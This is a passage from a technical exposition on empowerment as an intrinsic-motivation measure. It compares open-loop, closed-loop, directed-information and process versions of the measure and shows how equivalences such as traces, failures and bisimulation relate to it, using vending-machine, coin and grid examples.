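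If the outcome is the whole sequence of readings and the policies react to those readings, the two definitions give the same value. Abel and colleagues do not state this, but the proof is short. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(Π; O₁…Oₙ) is the sum of the terms I(Π; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁). Given the earlier readings, the policy determines the actions up to step t, and it can affect Oₜ only through those actions. Each term therefore equals I(A₁…Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁…Oₜ₋₁), which is the matching term of the directed information. A policy that randomises its actions is equivalent to a random draw among deterministic policies, so the two maximisations cover the same range of behaviour.

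Every term in the sum depends only on the probability of each sequence of readings given the actions. Trace-distribution equivalent models assign the same probabilities, so they also give the same value for this version of empowerment. The reversal on the checkerboard therefore occurs within a single model, which gives opposite rankings depending on whether the inputs are fixed sequences or policies.

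### Why Shannon's theorem does not apply

Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback cannot raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, which is one whose table of probabilities is the same at every use, regardless of what happened before. His result does not apply to the examples above, because their probabilities depend on earlier steps. If the lamp went dark again before each step, its channel would be memoryless, and seeing whether the last press lit the lamp would not help with the next press.

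Shannon's theorem covers only cases where the same table of probabilities applies at every step. This excludes a lamp that keeps its setting. Pressing the button may turn a dark lamp on or a lit lamp off, so an agent that wants light needs to know whether the lamp is already lit. The checkerboard is also excluded, because "up" is a safe move on one colour and a reset on the other. In both cases, feedback shows the agent which table applies to its next action.

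### Final outcomes, whole histories and process empowerment

Capdepuy's version counts the whole sequence of readings as the outcome, while the original empowerment counts only the last one. In the open grid, this change alone raised five-step empowerment from 5.93 to 11.61 bits, with no randomness or feedback. An increase in empowerment after switching to directed information may therefore come from counting every reading rather than from the agent's ability to react.

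Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, keep the last reading as the outcome. Their process empowerment is the maximum, over reactive policies, of

I(O₁…Oₙ₋₁, A₁…Aₙ; Oₙ)

so the readings along the way appear on the input side, together with the actions. In a deterministic world, the actions already determine those readings, and process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment. In a random world, the formula also counts information about the final reading that comes from chance events along the way. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge this. For the lamp with the unconnected buttons, process empowerment is one bit, because the first reading predicts the last one perfectly. This makes process empowerment an upper bound on the capacity from policies to final readings, and sometimes a loose one.

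Tiomkin and colleagues suggest a purer version that leaves the intermediate readings out of the logarithm but still lets the policies react to them. They have no convergent algorithm for it yet. It would also need careful definition, because if the probabilities in the logarithm are ordinary conditional probabilities, it is the mutual information between the actions and the final reading, which gives the powerless agent one bit for copying what it sees.

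The main experiment is a grid in which a three-step bridge crosses water to a large open area. Wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose, and an agent that falls into the water can never affect anything again. Open-loop empowerment fell towards the middle of the bridge and then rose again, so an agent that always moved to higher values would have stayed on the near side. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge. The two measures agreed when there was no wind. As the wind increased, both fell on average, but open-loop empowerment fell faster.

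The growing gap reflects more than the value of feedback. Process empowerment would exceed open-loop empowerment to some extent even if the agent followed fixed sequences, because the intermediate readings show where the wind has blown it. Computing the capacity from policies to final positions would separate the two effects. Still, the paper's other experiments suggest that process empowerment is at least a useful guide to action. In one, a preset controller steered the agent down a hallway and into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle that the controller had not been designed for. Mixing in moves towards higher open-loop empowerment got the agent around the obstacle when there was no noise, but not once one move in five was random. Moves towards higher process empowerment still worked at that noise level.

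### Empowerment and plasticity

Directed information compares two sequences of the same length, both starting at the first step. Abel and colleagues generalise it to any window of actions, from step a to step b, and any window of readings, from step c to step d:

I(A_a…A_b → O_c…O_d) = Σ I(A_a…A_min(b,i); O_i | A₁…A_a₋₁, O₁…O_i₋₁), with i running from max(a,c) to d

The formula conditions on actions before the window because an earlier action could affect both later actions and later readings, and so make them look connected.

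If both windows cover all n steps, the new formula is the same as Capdepuy's. Abel and colleagues also claim that it then gives the original empowerment for agents that cannot react, but their proof replaces the last reading with the whole sequence of readings. The open grid is a counterexample, because the new formula gives the higher value there, the one for paths. Narrowing the second window to the last reading does not fix the problem, because the formula then leaves out everything the earlier readings had already revealed, and the value drops to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

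The generalised formula can also be applied in the other direction, from an agent's observations to its actions. Abel and colleagues call this directed information the agent's plasticity, and it measures how much the agent's observations shape its behaviour. Agent and environment are symmetric in this framework because each sends signals to the other, so the plasticity of each is the empowerment of the other. In their example of two poker players who observe each other's moves, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

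They then prove that the two quantities compete. By their generalised conservation law, an agent's empowerment over one pair of windows and its plasticity over the same pair reversed add up to a single mutual information. This sum can't exceed what either sequence is able to carry:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(k log₂|A|, m log₂|O|)

where k and m are the numbers of actions and readings in the windows, and |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and readings. (The printed theorem uses the differences b − a and d − c, which are one less than the number of steps. For a single step it would allow no information at all, although a working light switch transmits one bit.) To illustrate the trade-off, Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room chance alone controls the light, in the rightmost room the lever does, and the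 rooms in between mix the two. The mouse has the most to learn on the left and the most control on the right.

However, the theorem is about how an agent behaves, whereas empowerment usually refers to what an agent could do. The difference matters most for an agent that never acts randomly. Its past readings determine its actions, so the actions add no information beyond those readings. Every term of the directed information is therefore zero, and the agent has no empowerment by this measure, even if it navigates with perfect reliability. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) gives an example with two states and two actions. The policy with the most plasticity was deterministic, with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment, while the policy with the most empowerment chose randomly in both states. The trade-off limits how much an agent's actions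 can both respond to events and be a source of new ones, but it does not show that an agent with many options must be bad at learning.

### When fixed sequences are good enough

Gregor and colleagues conclude that "one should not use open loop policies even to measure empowerment". They compare open-loop planning to crossing a city by following a list of movements fixed in advance, which would almost certainly get a pedestrian run over. Their conclusion is right for worlds like the checkerboard but too strong as a general rule.

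In a deterministic world with a known start, feedback adds nothing to empowerment over final readings, and fixed sequences take much less computation. The algorithm of Tiomkin, Salge and Polani avoids listing every reactive policy. It extends Blahut–Arimoto by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities of the next action separately for each possible history until they converge. But with five actions, five possible readings and three steps, there are 651 histories, compared with 125 fixed sequences, and each further step adds 25 times as many new histories as the step before.

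Open-loop empowerment also has shortcuts that no one has yet worked out for process empowerment. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, assume that the agent can give a physical system only small pushes, so that the effect of each push on later states is nearly proportional to its size. If the noise is Gaussian, empowerment in natural units becomes

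½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), with the sum running over independent patterns of pushes

where ρᵢ measures how strongly the system responds to pattern i, and σᵢ is the share of a fixed energy budget that the agent spends on it. One then only has to find the best division of the budget, for which there is a standard method. The same formula covers final states and whole trajectories, and a controller based on it balanced inverted pendulums without any reward. It also ties empowerment to a well-understood property of physical systems, their sensitivity to small disturbances. But the approximation describes small deviations from the path the system would take on its own. It is not suited to a world where one wrong step changes everything that follows.

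The 2025 paper on process empowerment describes the worlds of earlier experiments as "forgiving", because the agent's control declined gradually as noise increased. Open-loop empowerment may be too low everywhere in such a world and still rank the states sensibly. The ranking becomes unreliable when a small accident that the agent could easily have corrected leads to a state it can't get out of, as on the checkerboard and the bridge.

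Researchers still use both versions. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) describes the standard controller as one that evaluates fixed action sequences. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) defines empowerment with reactive policies in order to measure control over states many steps ahead. The open-loop value is exact, even on the checkerboard, for an agent that receives no readings until its last action is over, because that agent would fall.

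## Two drinks machines with the same traces

States with the same traces can differ in empowerment, as in the open grid, where every move is always available. Traces are more informative where some actions can fail, as on a vending machine.

Girlando and Montesi (2026), in *Library-Grade Modal Logic*, use a pair of machines that they describe as Milner's standard example. Both machines take a coin and serve tea or coffee. Machine P accepts the coin and then lets the customer choose. In machine Q, the choice happens as the coin drops, and afterwards only one of the two buttons works. With a dot for "then" and a plus sign for "or", the machines are

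P = coin.(tea + coffee)

Q = coin.tea + coin.coffee

Milner's version of Q has no probabilities, but empowerment requires them, so suppose a fair toss inside the machine determines which button works. Suppose also that the customer may wait instead of pressing a button, and that each machine handles only one purchase. Both machines then have the same five traces: the empty sequence, "coin", "coin, tea", "coin, coffee" and "coin, wait". Pressing a dead button adds no trace, because only successful actions count.

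P and Q are therefore trace-set equivalent, but they are not bisimilar. Girlando and Montesi give a computer-checked proof of this. After the coin, P is in a state where both drinks are available, and Q has no such state.

### Empowerment before the coin goes in

The starting state is the one before the customer inserts a coin, and the horizon is two steps. The first action has to be "coin", so the customer chooses only the second. The sensor shows whether the tray holds tea, coffee or nothing. A dead button leaves the tray empty.

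In P, each of the three second actions leads to its own reading, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. In Q, the channel for fixed sequences is

| Second action | Tea | Coffee | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press tea | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Press coffee | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two buttons are symmetric, so some best mixture gives them equal weight. Let the customer press each with probability p and wait the rest of the time. The tray then holds a drink with probability p, and the drink is equally likely to be tea or coffee. If h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, the uncertainty about the tray is h(p) + p bits. Each press leaves one bit of uncertainty and waiting leaves none, so H(Y|X) is 2p. The mutual information is

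I = h(p) + p − 2p = h(p) − p

which is largest at p = 1/3, where it equals 0.918 − 0.333 = 0.585 bits, or log₂ 1.5. This is Q's open-loop empowerment, exactly one bit less than P's.

Now add a light that comes on above the working button after the coin and goes out at the customer's next action. A customer who always presses the lit button always gets a drink, and a customer who waits never does. These two policies have no outcome in common, so closed-loop empowerment is at least one bit. It can't be more. Write L for the result of the toss and Π for the customer's policy. The policy has no influence on the toss, so

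I(Π;Y) ≤ I(Π;Y,L) = I(Π;Y|L) ≤ H(Y|L) ≤ 1

The last step holds because, after the toss, the tray can only end up with the one available drink or nothing. The customer controls whether the tray gets a drink but not which one.

A customer without the light gains nothing from sensor feedback, since the tray is empty after the coin in either case. State feedback gives one bit even without the light, because the policy can depend on which button works.

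The choice of output also matters. If the outcome includes the light as well as the tray, even fixed sequences give one bit, although the customer is no more likely to get tea than before. The customer picks a button at random, and anyone who later sees the light and the tray can work out which button it was.

Process empowerment, which treats the intermediate readings as part of the input, is 1.585 bits for Q with the light, the same as for P. If the customer presses the lit button two-thirds of the time, all three tray readings are equally likely, and the light and the action together determine the reading. Part of that value comes from the machine's toss. Without the light, process empowerment is 0.585 bits.

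So Q without a light is less empowering than P in every version, by one bit if the policy can use only readings and by at least 0.585 bits if it can use the full state. The two machines have the same trace set, because "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee" are both in it whether the customer or the machine chooses the drink. Therefore no version of empowerment considered so far is a function of the trace set. The argument and the values are elementary derivations, not published results. An agent that learned its model only from records of successful purchases could easily mistake Q for P.

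More drinks make the gap larger. With ten drinks and one working button, P gives log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits, while Q gives one bit with the light and 0.33 bits without it.

### Does the result depend on the dead button?

One could object that these numbers depend more on how dead buttons are treated than on a difference between the machines. An empty tray looks the same after a failed press as after waiting, but a different sensor would distinguish the two cases. The values under other conventions partly support this objection.

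| Convention | P | Q, fixed sequences, no light | Q, reactive policies, with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dead button reads "nothing" | 1.585 | 0.585 | 1 |
| The same, but the customer cannot wait | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A dead button sounds a buzzer | 1.585 | 1.272 | 1.585 |
| The customer may press only working buttons | 1.585 | 0 | 1 |

With the buzzer, the customer can always tell afterwards whether they pressed a button or waited. The two buttons alone have a capacity of half a bit, and waiting adds one more distinguishable option, so the total capacity is log₂(2^0.5 + 1), or 1.272 bits. In the last row, the only fixed plan sure to be permitted is to insert the coin and wait, so the customer has no choice.

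Open-loop empowerment is lower in Q than in P under every convention, but closed-loop empowerment is not always lower. With the buzzer and the light, Q's customer can choose between a drink, a buzz and silence. P also offers three distinguishable results, though the two machines are not equally good for someone who wants tea. Without the option to wait, the customer can press the dead button on purpose to the same effect, and both machines give one bit.

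These ties occur only because there are two drinks. If hot chocolate is added, and only one of the three buttons works in Q, P gives two bits, or 1.585 if the customer cannot wait. A reactive customer of Q, even with the light, can bring about at most three outcomes (a drink, a buzz or silence), so Q gives at most 1.585 bits, or one bit without waiting. P then has the higher value under all four conventions, although the two machines still have the same trace sets.

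A fifth convention would count pressing a dead button as a successful action with no effect. This makes the trace set less informative. P and Q would still be equivalent, but they would also be equivalent to a broken machine that accepts every press, never serves anything, and has zero empowerment over the tray.

### Recording refusals

A customer using Q sometimes finds that a button does not work, which never happens with P. We can add this fact to the traces without using an equivalence as strict as bisimulation.

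Van Glabbeek describes a test for it. To the display that names the current action, he adds a switch for each action, with which an observer can block the action or leave it free. The machine runs by itself but can perform only free actions. If everything it could do next is blocked, the display goes blank, and the observer writes down the actions so far and the set of actions that were free. This record is a failure pair. In symbols, the failures of a state x are

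F(x) = { (σ, X) : x –σ→ x′ for some state x′ in which no action in X is available }

where σ is a sequence of actions and X a set of actions. Two states are **failures equivalent** if they have the same failures.

Suppose the observer frees only the tea action after the coin. P always serves tea, whereas Q goes blank half the time. The pair (coin, {tea}) is therefore a failure of Q but not of P, and so is (coin, {coffee}). Neither machine can refuse tea and coffee together. Recording only whether a machine ever gets stuck by itself would not distinguish P from Q, because both always complete the purchase when every action is free.

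Van Glabbeek also describes tests closer to a customer's experience, in which the observer presses buttons, some of which will not go down. He attributes these tests to Milner, whose 1980 book on communicating systems includes a chapter called *Experimenting on nondeterministic machines*. Without a signal that the previous action has finished, the observer learns only the traces.

Failures equivalence lies between trace-set equivalence and bisimulation. It separates P from Q, but not every pair of machines that branch differently. One of van Glabbeek's counterexamples, put in terms of drinks, adds a third possibility to Q, in which the coin leaves both buttons working. This machine has the same failures as Q, since each can refuse tea or refuse coffee, but not both at once. They are not bisimilar, because Q has no state in which both buttons work. If the three possibilities are equally likely,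 each button works two times in three, and open-loop empowerment is 0.82 bits instead of Q's 0.585. Lamps that show all the available actions would distinguish the two machines.

In that example the buttons also work more often, which accounts for some of the increase. *A Constructive Equivalence between Computation Tree Logic and Failure Trace Testing* (2019) has a cleaner pair of coffee machines. Both machines take a coin and then have either tea or coffee ready, and the customer may bang on the machine. A bang makes the first machine switch to the other drink, while the second keeps the drink it had. The two machines have the same failures, because after the coin, with or without a bang, each may be ready to serve only tea or only coffee.

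Suppose each machine's toss is fair, the customer gets three attempts after the coin, and the outcome is what ends up in the tray. On the first machine, "tea, bang, tea" always produces tea. If tea was ready, the first press gets it and the remaining attempts do nothing. If coffee was ready, the bang switches the machine to tea and the second press gets it. "Coffee, bang, coffee" works the same way, and a customer who only waits gets nothing, so empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. On the stubborn machine it is one bit, by the same argument as for Q with the light, because the customer can take the available drink or leave it but cannot change it. These values are for fixed plans, and reactive policies do not raise them.

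Failures equivalence misses this difference because a failure pair ends at the first refusal, while the customer carries on. Van Glabbeek's failure traces continue past the refusal, so they include the sequence "coin, coffee refused, bang, coffee", which is possible on the first machine but not on the stubborn one. *Failure Trace Semantics for a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (van Glabbeek, 2020) supports using this stricter criterion for systems that can react when nothing happens, such as processes that give up waiting and do something else. If a component of such a system is replaced by one that is trace-equivalent or failures-equivalent to it, the new system may not be equivalent to the original by that same criterion. Failure trace equivalence is the least strict refinement of these criteria that avoids this problem.

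However, none of these criteria involves probabilities, and that alone prevents them from determining empowerment. If the toss in Q favours tea nine times in ten, the machine has the same traces, failures and failure traces as the fair version, and is even bisimilar to it in the original, non-probabilistic sense. But its open-loop empowerment rises from 0.585 to 0.80 bits.

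## A coin tossed before or after the agent's choice

Unlike the criteria applied to the drinks machines, trace-distribution equivalence compares the probabilities of readings. These probabilities determine any version of empowerment in which the policies and the outcome involve only readings. But the same chance event can occur at different moments in two models that are equivalent in this sense, and that can affect what a policy with access to the model's hidden state could achieve.

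### Two machines and a coin

Each machine has three buttons and a coin under a cup. The agent must press "start" first and then either b or c, which shows the coin and ends the run. In machine E ("early"), pressing start tosses the coin. Button b then lifts the cup, while button c turns the coin over before lifting it. In machine L ("late"), pressing start only unlocks b and c, either of which tosses the coin and shows it.

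After start, E is in state s1 (heads under the cup) or s2 (tails), with probability 1/2 each. L is always in state t. All three states give the reading "covered".

| State after start | Button b shows | Button c shows |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | heads | tails |
| s2 | tails | heads |
| t | heads or tails, 1/2 each | heads or tails, 1/2 each |

Whichever button the agent presses, each machine is equally likely to end with heads or tails, so E and L are trace-distribution equivalent.

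They are not bisimilar. Under b, s1 always leads to heads and s2 always leads to tails, while t leads to each half the time. Heads and tails are different readings, so no bisimulation can relate t to s1 or s2. It can't relate s1 to s2 either, although they differ only in which button does what. Pressing start takes L into the class of t with probability one and takes E into it with probability zero, so the two starting states are not bisimilar.

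Castro and colleagues use a simpler pair of models to show that trace-distribution equivalent states need not be bisimilar. Both models have a single action and a random split between two futures, which happens at the first step in one model and at the second step in the other. With only one action, the agent has no choice to make, so its empowerment is zero in both models. The timing of a chance event can affect empowerment only if the agent has a choice to make after it.

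In E and L, the agent has that choice. Take the starting state, a horizon of two steps and the final reading as the outcome. The only fixed sequences are "start, b" and "start, c", and both give heads half the time, so open-loop empowerment is zero in both machines. Sensor feedback adds nothing, because the reading after start is always "covered". With state feedback, E has four policies:

| Policy in E | Heads | Tails |
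|---|---|---|
| Always press b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always press c | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Press b in s1 and c in s2 | 1 | 0 |
| Press c in s1 and b in s2 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can now choose between heads and tails, which gives it one bit of empowerment. In L, the agent learns only that the machine is in t from state feedback, so its empowerment remains zero. These values and the arguments below are elementary derivations unless a source is named.

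This gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a hidden number from 0 to k − 1 is drawn at random at the start, and the agent then presses one of k buttons with the same numbers. The display shows the sum of the two numbers, minus k if the sum is k or more. Without knowledge of the hidden number, every button makes every display equally likely, so the agent has zero empowerment. A policy that depends on the hidden number can produce any chosen display, which gives log₂ k bits of empowerment, or 10 bits for 1,024 buttons. The one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher, hides messages with the same arithmetic.

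### What the trace distribution determines

Consider any policy that sees only past actions and readings. Let hₜ₋₁ be the history of actions and readings before step t, and let π(aₜ|hₜ₋₁) be the probability that the policy then picks action aₜ. The probability that a run from state x₀ contains the actions a₁…aₙ and the readings s₀…sₙ is

Σ Π π(aₜ|hₜ₋₁) P(xₜ|xₜ₋₁,aₜ)

where the product runs over the steps t from 1 to n, and the sum runs over all state paths x₁…xₙ that give those readings. All these paths share the same history at every step, so the factors π(aₜ|hₜ₋₁) are the same for each path and can go in front of the sum. What remains inside the sum is the trace distribution:

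[Π π(aₜ|hₜ₋₁)] × P(s₀,…,sₙ | x₀, a₁…aₙ)

The first factor depends only on the policy, and the second is the same in any two trace-distribution equivalent models. Under any given policy of this kind, each history therefore has the same probability in both models.

The two models therefore have equal open-loop empowerment and equal closed-loop empowerment with sensor feedback, whether the outcome is the last reading or the whole sequence of readings. The same holds for process empowerment and the version based on directed information, since both depend only on the probabilities of actions and readings.

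The proof fails for state feedback, because the policy can then act differently on two paths that share a history. In E, the probability of heads is

½ π(b|s1) + ½ π(c|s2)

A policy that sees only "covered" must use the same probabilities in s1 and s2. Since π(b) and π(c) add up to one, the probability of heads is always 1/2. With state feedback, both terms can reach their maximum at once, in which case the machine always shows heads.

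The theorem also fails if the outcome includes hidden states, even for fixed sequences. Suppose the agent in E presses b or c at random. Anyone who knows how the coin landed under the cup and sees the final face can work out which button the agent pressed, so open-loop empowerment over the sequence of states is one bit in E, whereas it is zero in L.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) combines state feedback with the full sequence of states as the outcome. This suits the paper's setting, in which a robot assists a person who sees the full state. But for a person who cannot see under E's cup, the same formula gives one bit of empowerment over a coin they do not control.

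Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study how much the sequence of states reveals about a person's goal, and warn that a goal can be easy to identify without being achieved. In E, for example, if a person presses b when hoping for heads and c when hoping for tails, an observer who can see under the cup always learns the goal, but the person achieves it only half the time.

Limited sensing can also reduce empowerment in another way. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that sensing is a bottleneck for control over observations in deterministic worlds, because actions can affect the final reading only through the final state of the world and of the interface that senses it. In E, the agent lacks control because it could not see the coin when it had to choose a button, even though it sees the final result perfectly.

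In some frameworks, E and L are the same object. Abel and colleagues, for example, define an environment as a function from histories of actions and observations to probabilities for the next observation. Such an environment has no hidden states, so state feedback has no meaning in it.

### What would the other button have shown?

The early toss alone does not give E its one bit, which also depends on how the outcomes of the two buttons are related. Two variants of E differ in this relation. In one, start tosses two coins under separate cups, and each button lifts its own cup. In the other, start tosses a single coin, and both buttons reveal it without turning it over.

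| Machine | Sensor feedback | State feedback | Average one-step empowerment after start |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: one coin, which c turns over | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two coins, one for each button | 0 | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| One coin, which neither button turns over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L: a toss after the choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four machines have the same trace distribution. With two coins, a policy that sees both can show heads unless both landed tails, and likewise for tails, so it shows the face it aims for with probability 3/4. The capacity is therefore 1 − h(3/4) = 0.189 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The average in the last column is higher because each one-step calculation takes the hidden state as given. The agent has one bit when the coins differ, which happens half the time, and none otherwise.

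No number of ordinary runs can tell these machines apart, because each run shows what one button did but not what the other would have done with the same toss. Statisticians who study causes face the same problem when they ask how a patient who received a drug would have done without it.

The issue also arises in simulators, which may draw random numbers during the run or derive them all from a seed set at the start. If the seed counts as part of the state, the simulator is an early-toss model, and a policy with state feedback can in principle depend on the outcome of every future chance event. Empowerment with state feedback then depends on a programming detail that doesn't affect the simulator's predictions.

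### Acting on states or on beliefs

The greedy rule rates each action by the empowerment of the states it leads to. Suppose an agent has one step left after its next move, and it can either press start on E or walk over to the lamp with the faulty button. Both s1 and s2 have one-step empowerment of one bit, while the lamp's is 0.322 bits, so an agent that rates model states will press start. But it cannot tell s1 from s2, so it has no control over the coin, whereas it would have had some control at the lamp. With L in place of E, the agent would go to the lamp under the same rule, since t has zero empowerment.

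Salge and colleagues note that they mostly adopt this "objective" perspective themselves, in which the states of the world are known. The alternative is to compute empowerment from the agent's belief, meaning the probability b(x) that it assigns to each state x. After action a and a new reading, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(x′) ∝ Σ b(x) P(x′|x,a), with the sum running over x, for every state x′ that gives the new reading

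All other states receive probability zero, and the agent rescales the rest to add up to one. Its one-step empowerment is then the capacity of the channel averaged over the belief,

p(s|b,a) = Σ b(x) p(s|x,a), with the sum running over x

If the agent in E believes that the coin shows heads with probability p, button b produces heads with probability p and button c with probability 1 − p. The capacity is 1 − h(p), which is zero at p = 0.5, 0.53 bits at p = 0.9, and one bit when the agent is certain. The two rooms with oppositely wired levers led to the same averaging, but there the agent did not know where it started. In E it knows the starting state, and the uncertainty comes from the coin toss during the run.

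The T-maze, a standard task in psychology, has a similar structure. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) use a version in which the agent can go left, go right or first look for a cue, and may get cheese or a shock. They compute empowerment as the channel capacity from actions to the observations the agent anticipates, and argue that exploration increases empowerment. If the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, choosing an arm is like choosing b or c in E. Without a cue, the agent has no control over whether it gets cheese or a shock. A cue that is right nine times in ten gives it 0.53 bits of empowerment, by the formula above.

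Capdepuy's inequality for partial knowledge implies that, on average, an extra reading cannot lower one-step empowerment computed from the agent's beliefs. A particular reading can still lower it, for example by showing the agent that its buttons are disconnected.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compute empowerment from beliefs in a larger world. The agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, each either full or empty. Every step uses one unit of energy, finding food provides 15, and an agent that runs out can no longer move. The agent learns whether a source is full only by standing on it, because its reading from anywhere else is pure noise. For each combination of position, energy and belief, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote ran the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on all 3,125 five-step action sequences,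 with the agent's final position, energy and food readings as the outcome.

The measure is open-loop, meaning that it projects the belief forward without updating it on what the agent would see along the way. If E had a glass cup, the measure would still give zero bits at the start, because it is computed over buttons chosen before the coin lands, even though an agent that can look at the coin before choosing has one bit. The printed formula also treats the final food reading as independent of the final energy for a given action sequence. That cannot be right at a food source, where both depend on whether there was food.

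In the experiment, the empowerment agent went to one food source and explored only a little around it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this to the five-step horizon, since the other source was eight steps away. They thought a horizon of ten would take too much computation. They compared the empowerment agent with agents that followed other principles, but not with an empowerment agent that knew which sources were full, so the experiment doesn't show how much using beliefs affected the agent's behaviour.

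### Predictions instead of hidden states

An agent can also do without hidden states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) describes an agent's situation by the probabilities of future observations. The basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions determine the prediction for every other test.

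For both E and L, the predictions after start are that b and c each show heads with probability 1/2. Any set of tests that works for one machine also works for the other, because the definition uses only the probabilities of observations given actions. The representation does not record that E has already tossed its coin.

Littman and colleagues illustrate the idea with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one position left or right at random, or leaves it in place if it would pass the end of the row. The action "reset" moves it to the rightmost position. The observation is 1 if the system was already there before the reset, and 0 otherwise. Right after a reset, another reset would certainly show 1. The probability of a 1 is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it falls toward 0.2 as the floats continue. The probability that a reset would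 show 1 now and the probability that it would show 1 after one more float are enough to determine all other predictions.

These predictions also determine the agent's one-step empowerment, although the paper does not calculate it. Floating always shows 0, and resetting shows 1 with some probability q, so the channel is the same as for a faulty lamp button that works with probability q. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit right after a reset, 0.322 after one or two floats, 0.228 after three or four, and eventually 0.114. An observer who could see the system's position would assign one bit to the rightmost position and zero to the other four, an average of 0.2 bits in the long run. For longer horizons, adding up the predictions for all tests with the same actions and final observation gives the channel for fixed action sequences.

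Littman and colleagues prove that for every environment with a finite hidden-state model, a predictive representation of this kind needs no more tests than the smallest such model has states. Every other prediction is a weighted sum of the predictions for those tests. The weights can be negative, so they are not probabilities of hidden states.

Rebuilding E with the agent's possible beliefs as its states gives the same result as using predictions. Pressing start always leads to the same belief, half heads and half tails, and either button then shows heads or tails with equal probability. This model has the same structure as L, so state feedback gives zero bits in both. Sensor feedback in E also gives zero bits, because the agent can compute its belief from past actions and readings, which makes sensor feedback in E equivalent to state feedback in the belief model.

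Castro and colleagues prove a general result behind this example. Two beliefs assign the same probabilities to all observations under every fixed action sequence exactly when they are bisimilar as beliefs. As in a deterministic world, this holds because an action and the observation after it determine the next belief. Their definition has to compare beliefs after each particular observation, because a looser definition that compares only the overall probabilities of reaching each class of beliefs can treat two clearly different models as equivalent. One of their examples amounts to comparing a model that shows either red then green or blue then yellow with a model that shows either blue then green or red then yellow.

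For models whose states are fully visible, Castro and colleagues also considered only fixed action sequences, and they conjectured that "a very similar analysis" would work for closed-loop policies. But if policies can react to the state while the outcome records only readings, E and L are no longer equivalent, because only E has a policy that always shows heads. This stricter equivalence is still weaker than bisimulation. The pair of models with a single action satisfies it, since there is only one policy to compare, but those models are not bisimilar.

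## Duplicate states: what bisimulation preserves

Bisimulation is strict enough to separate E from L, but bisimilar models can still differ on at least one version of empowerment. In one example, a model has two doors, each leading to an empty room that the agent can never leave. The rooms are identical and the sensor shows "room" in both, but the model has a separate state for each.

Empowerment is 0 bits if the outcome is the reading, because both doors lead to the same one, and 1 bit if the outcome is the state, because each door leads to a different one. With N doors leading to N identical rooms, empowerment is still 0 bits for readings but log₂ N bits for states, which is 10 bits for 1,024 rooms. The rooms are all bisimilar, so the quotient model has the same room behind every door, and its empowerment is 0 bits on either measure. State-valued empowerment therefore depends on how many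 copies of a state the model contains. These values and the arguments below are elementary derivations unless a source is named.

Copies like these arise easily. For example, a simulator may store which door a player used in a variable that affects nothing later. In the 2005 grid with a box that the agent could push but not sense, state-valued empowerment would have risen near the box, exactly as if the agent could sense it. An agent following the greedy rule with state-valued empowerment would walk past a working light switch (1 bit) to stand in front of four identical empty rooms (2 bits).

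### Why merging leaves empowerment over readings unchanged

Bisimilar models are trace-distribution equivalent, so they have the same empowerment over readings, both for fixed action sequences and for policies with sensor feedback. Policies with state feedback need a separate proof, because they can take different actions in two copies of the same room.

Let ξ be a history of states and actions in the detailed model, and let π(a|ξ) be the probability that the policy then chooses action a. Replacing every state in ξ by its class gives a coarser history h. Many detailed histories may match the same h. The corresponding policy for the quotient model averages over them:

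π̄(a|h) = Σ P(ξ|h) π(a|ξ), with the sum running over all ξ that match h

Each coarse history has the same probability in the detailed model under π as in the quotient under π̄. The two agree at the start. Suppose they agree up to h, whose last class is c. In the detailed model, the probability of h followed by action a and a move into class C is

Σ P(ξ) π(a|ξ) P(C|x_ξ,a)

where x_ξ is the last state of ξ. All these last states belong to c, and bisimulation requires them to have the same probability of moving into C under a. That probability can therefore go in front of the sum, as P̄(C|c,a). What remains is P(h) π̄(a|h), so the result is exactly the probability that the quotient assigns. Every class has a single reading, so the readings have the same probabilities too, both at the end and along the way.

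The averaged policy may be random even if the original was not. If chance puts the agent in one of two identical rooms, and the agent would press left in one and right in the other, then its counterpart in the quotient tosses a coin. But a random policy is equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy W at the start, with an action for every possible history. The outcome depends on the choice of Π only through W, so

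I(Π;Y) ≤ I(W;Y)

and the detailed model can't have more empowerment than the quotient. It can't have less either, since an agent in the detailed model can follow any quotient policy by ignoring which copy it is in. Ji and colleagues give a geometric picture of the same step. The outcome distributions that an agent can bring about form a convex polytope, and the skills that maximise mutual information sit at its corners. Averages of the corners add nothing.

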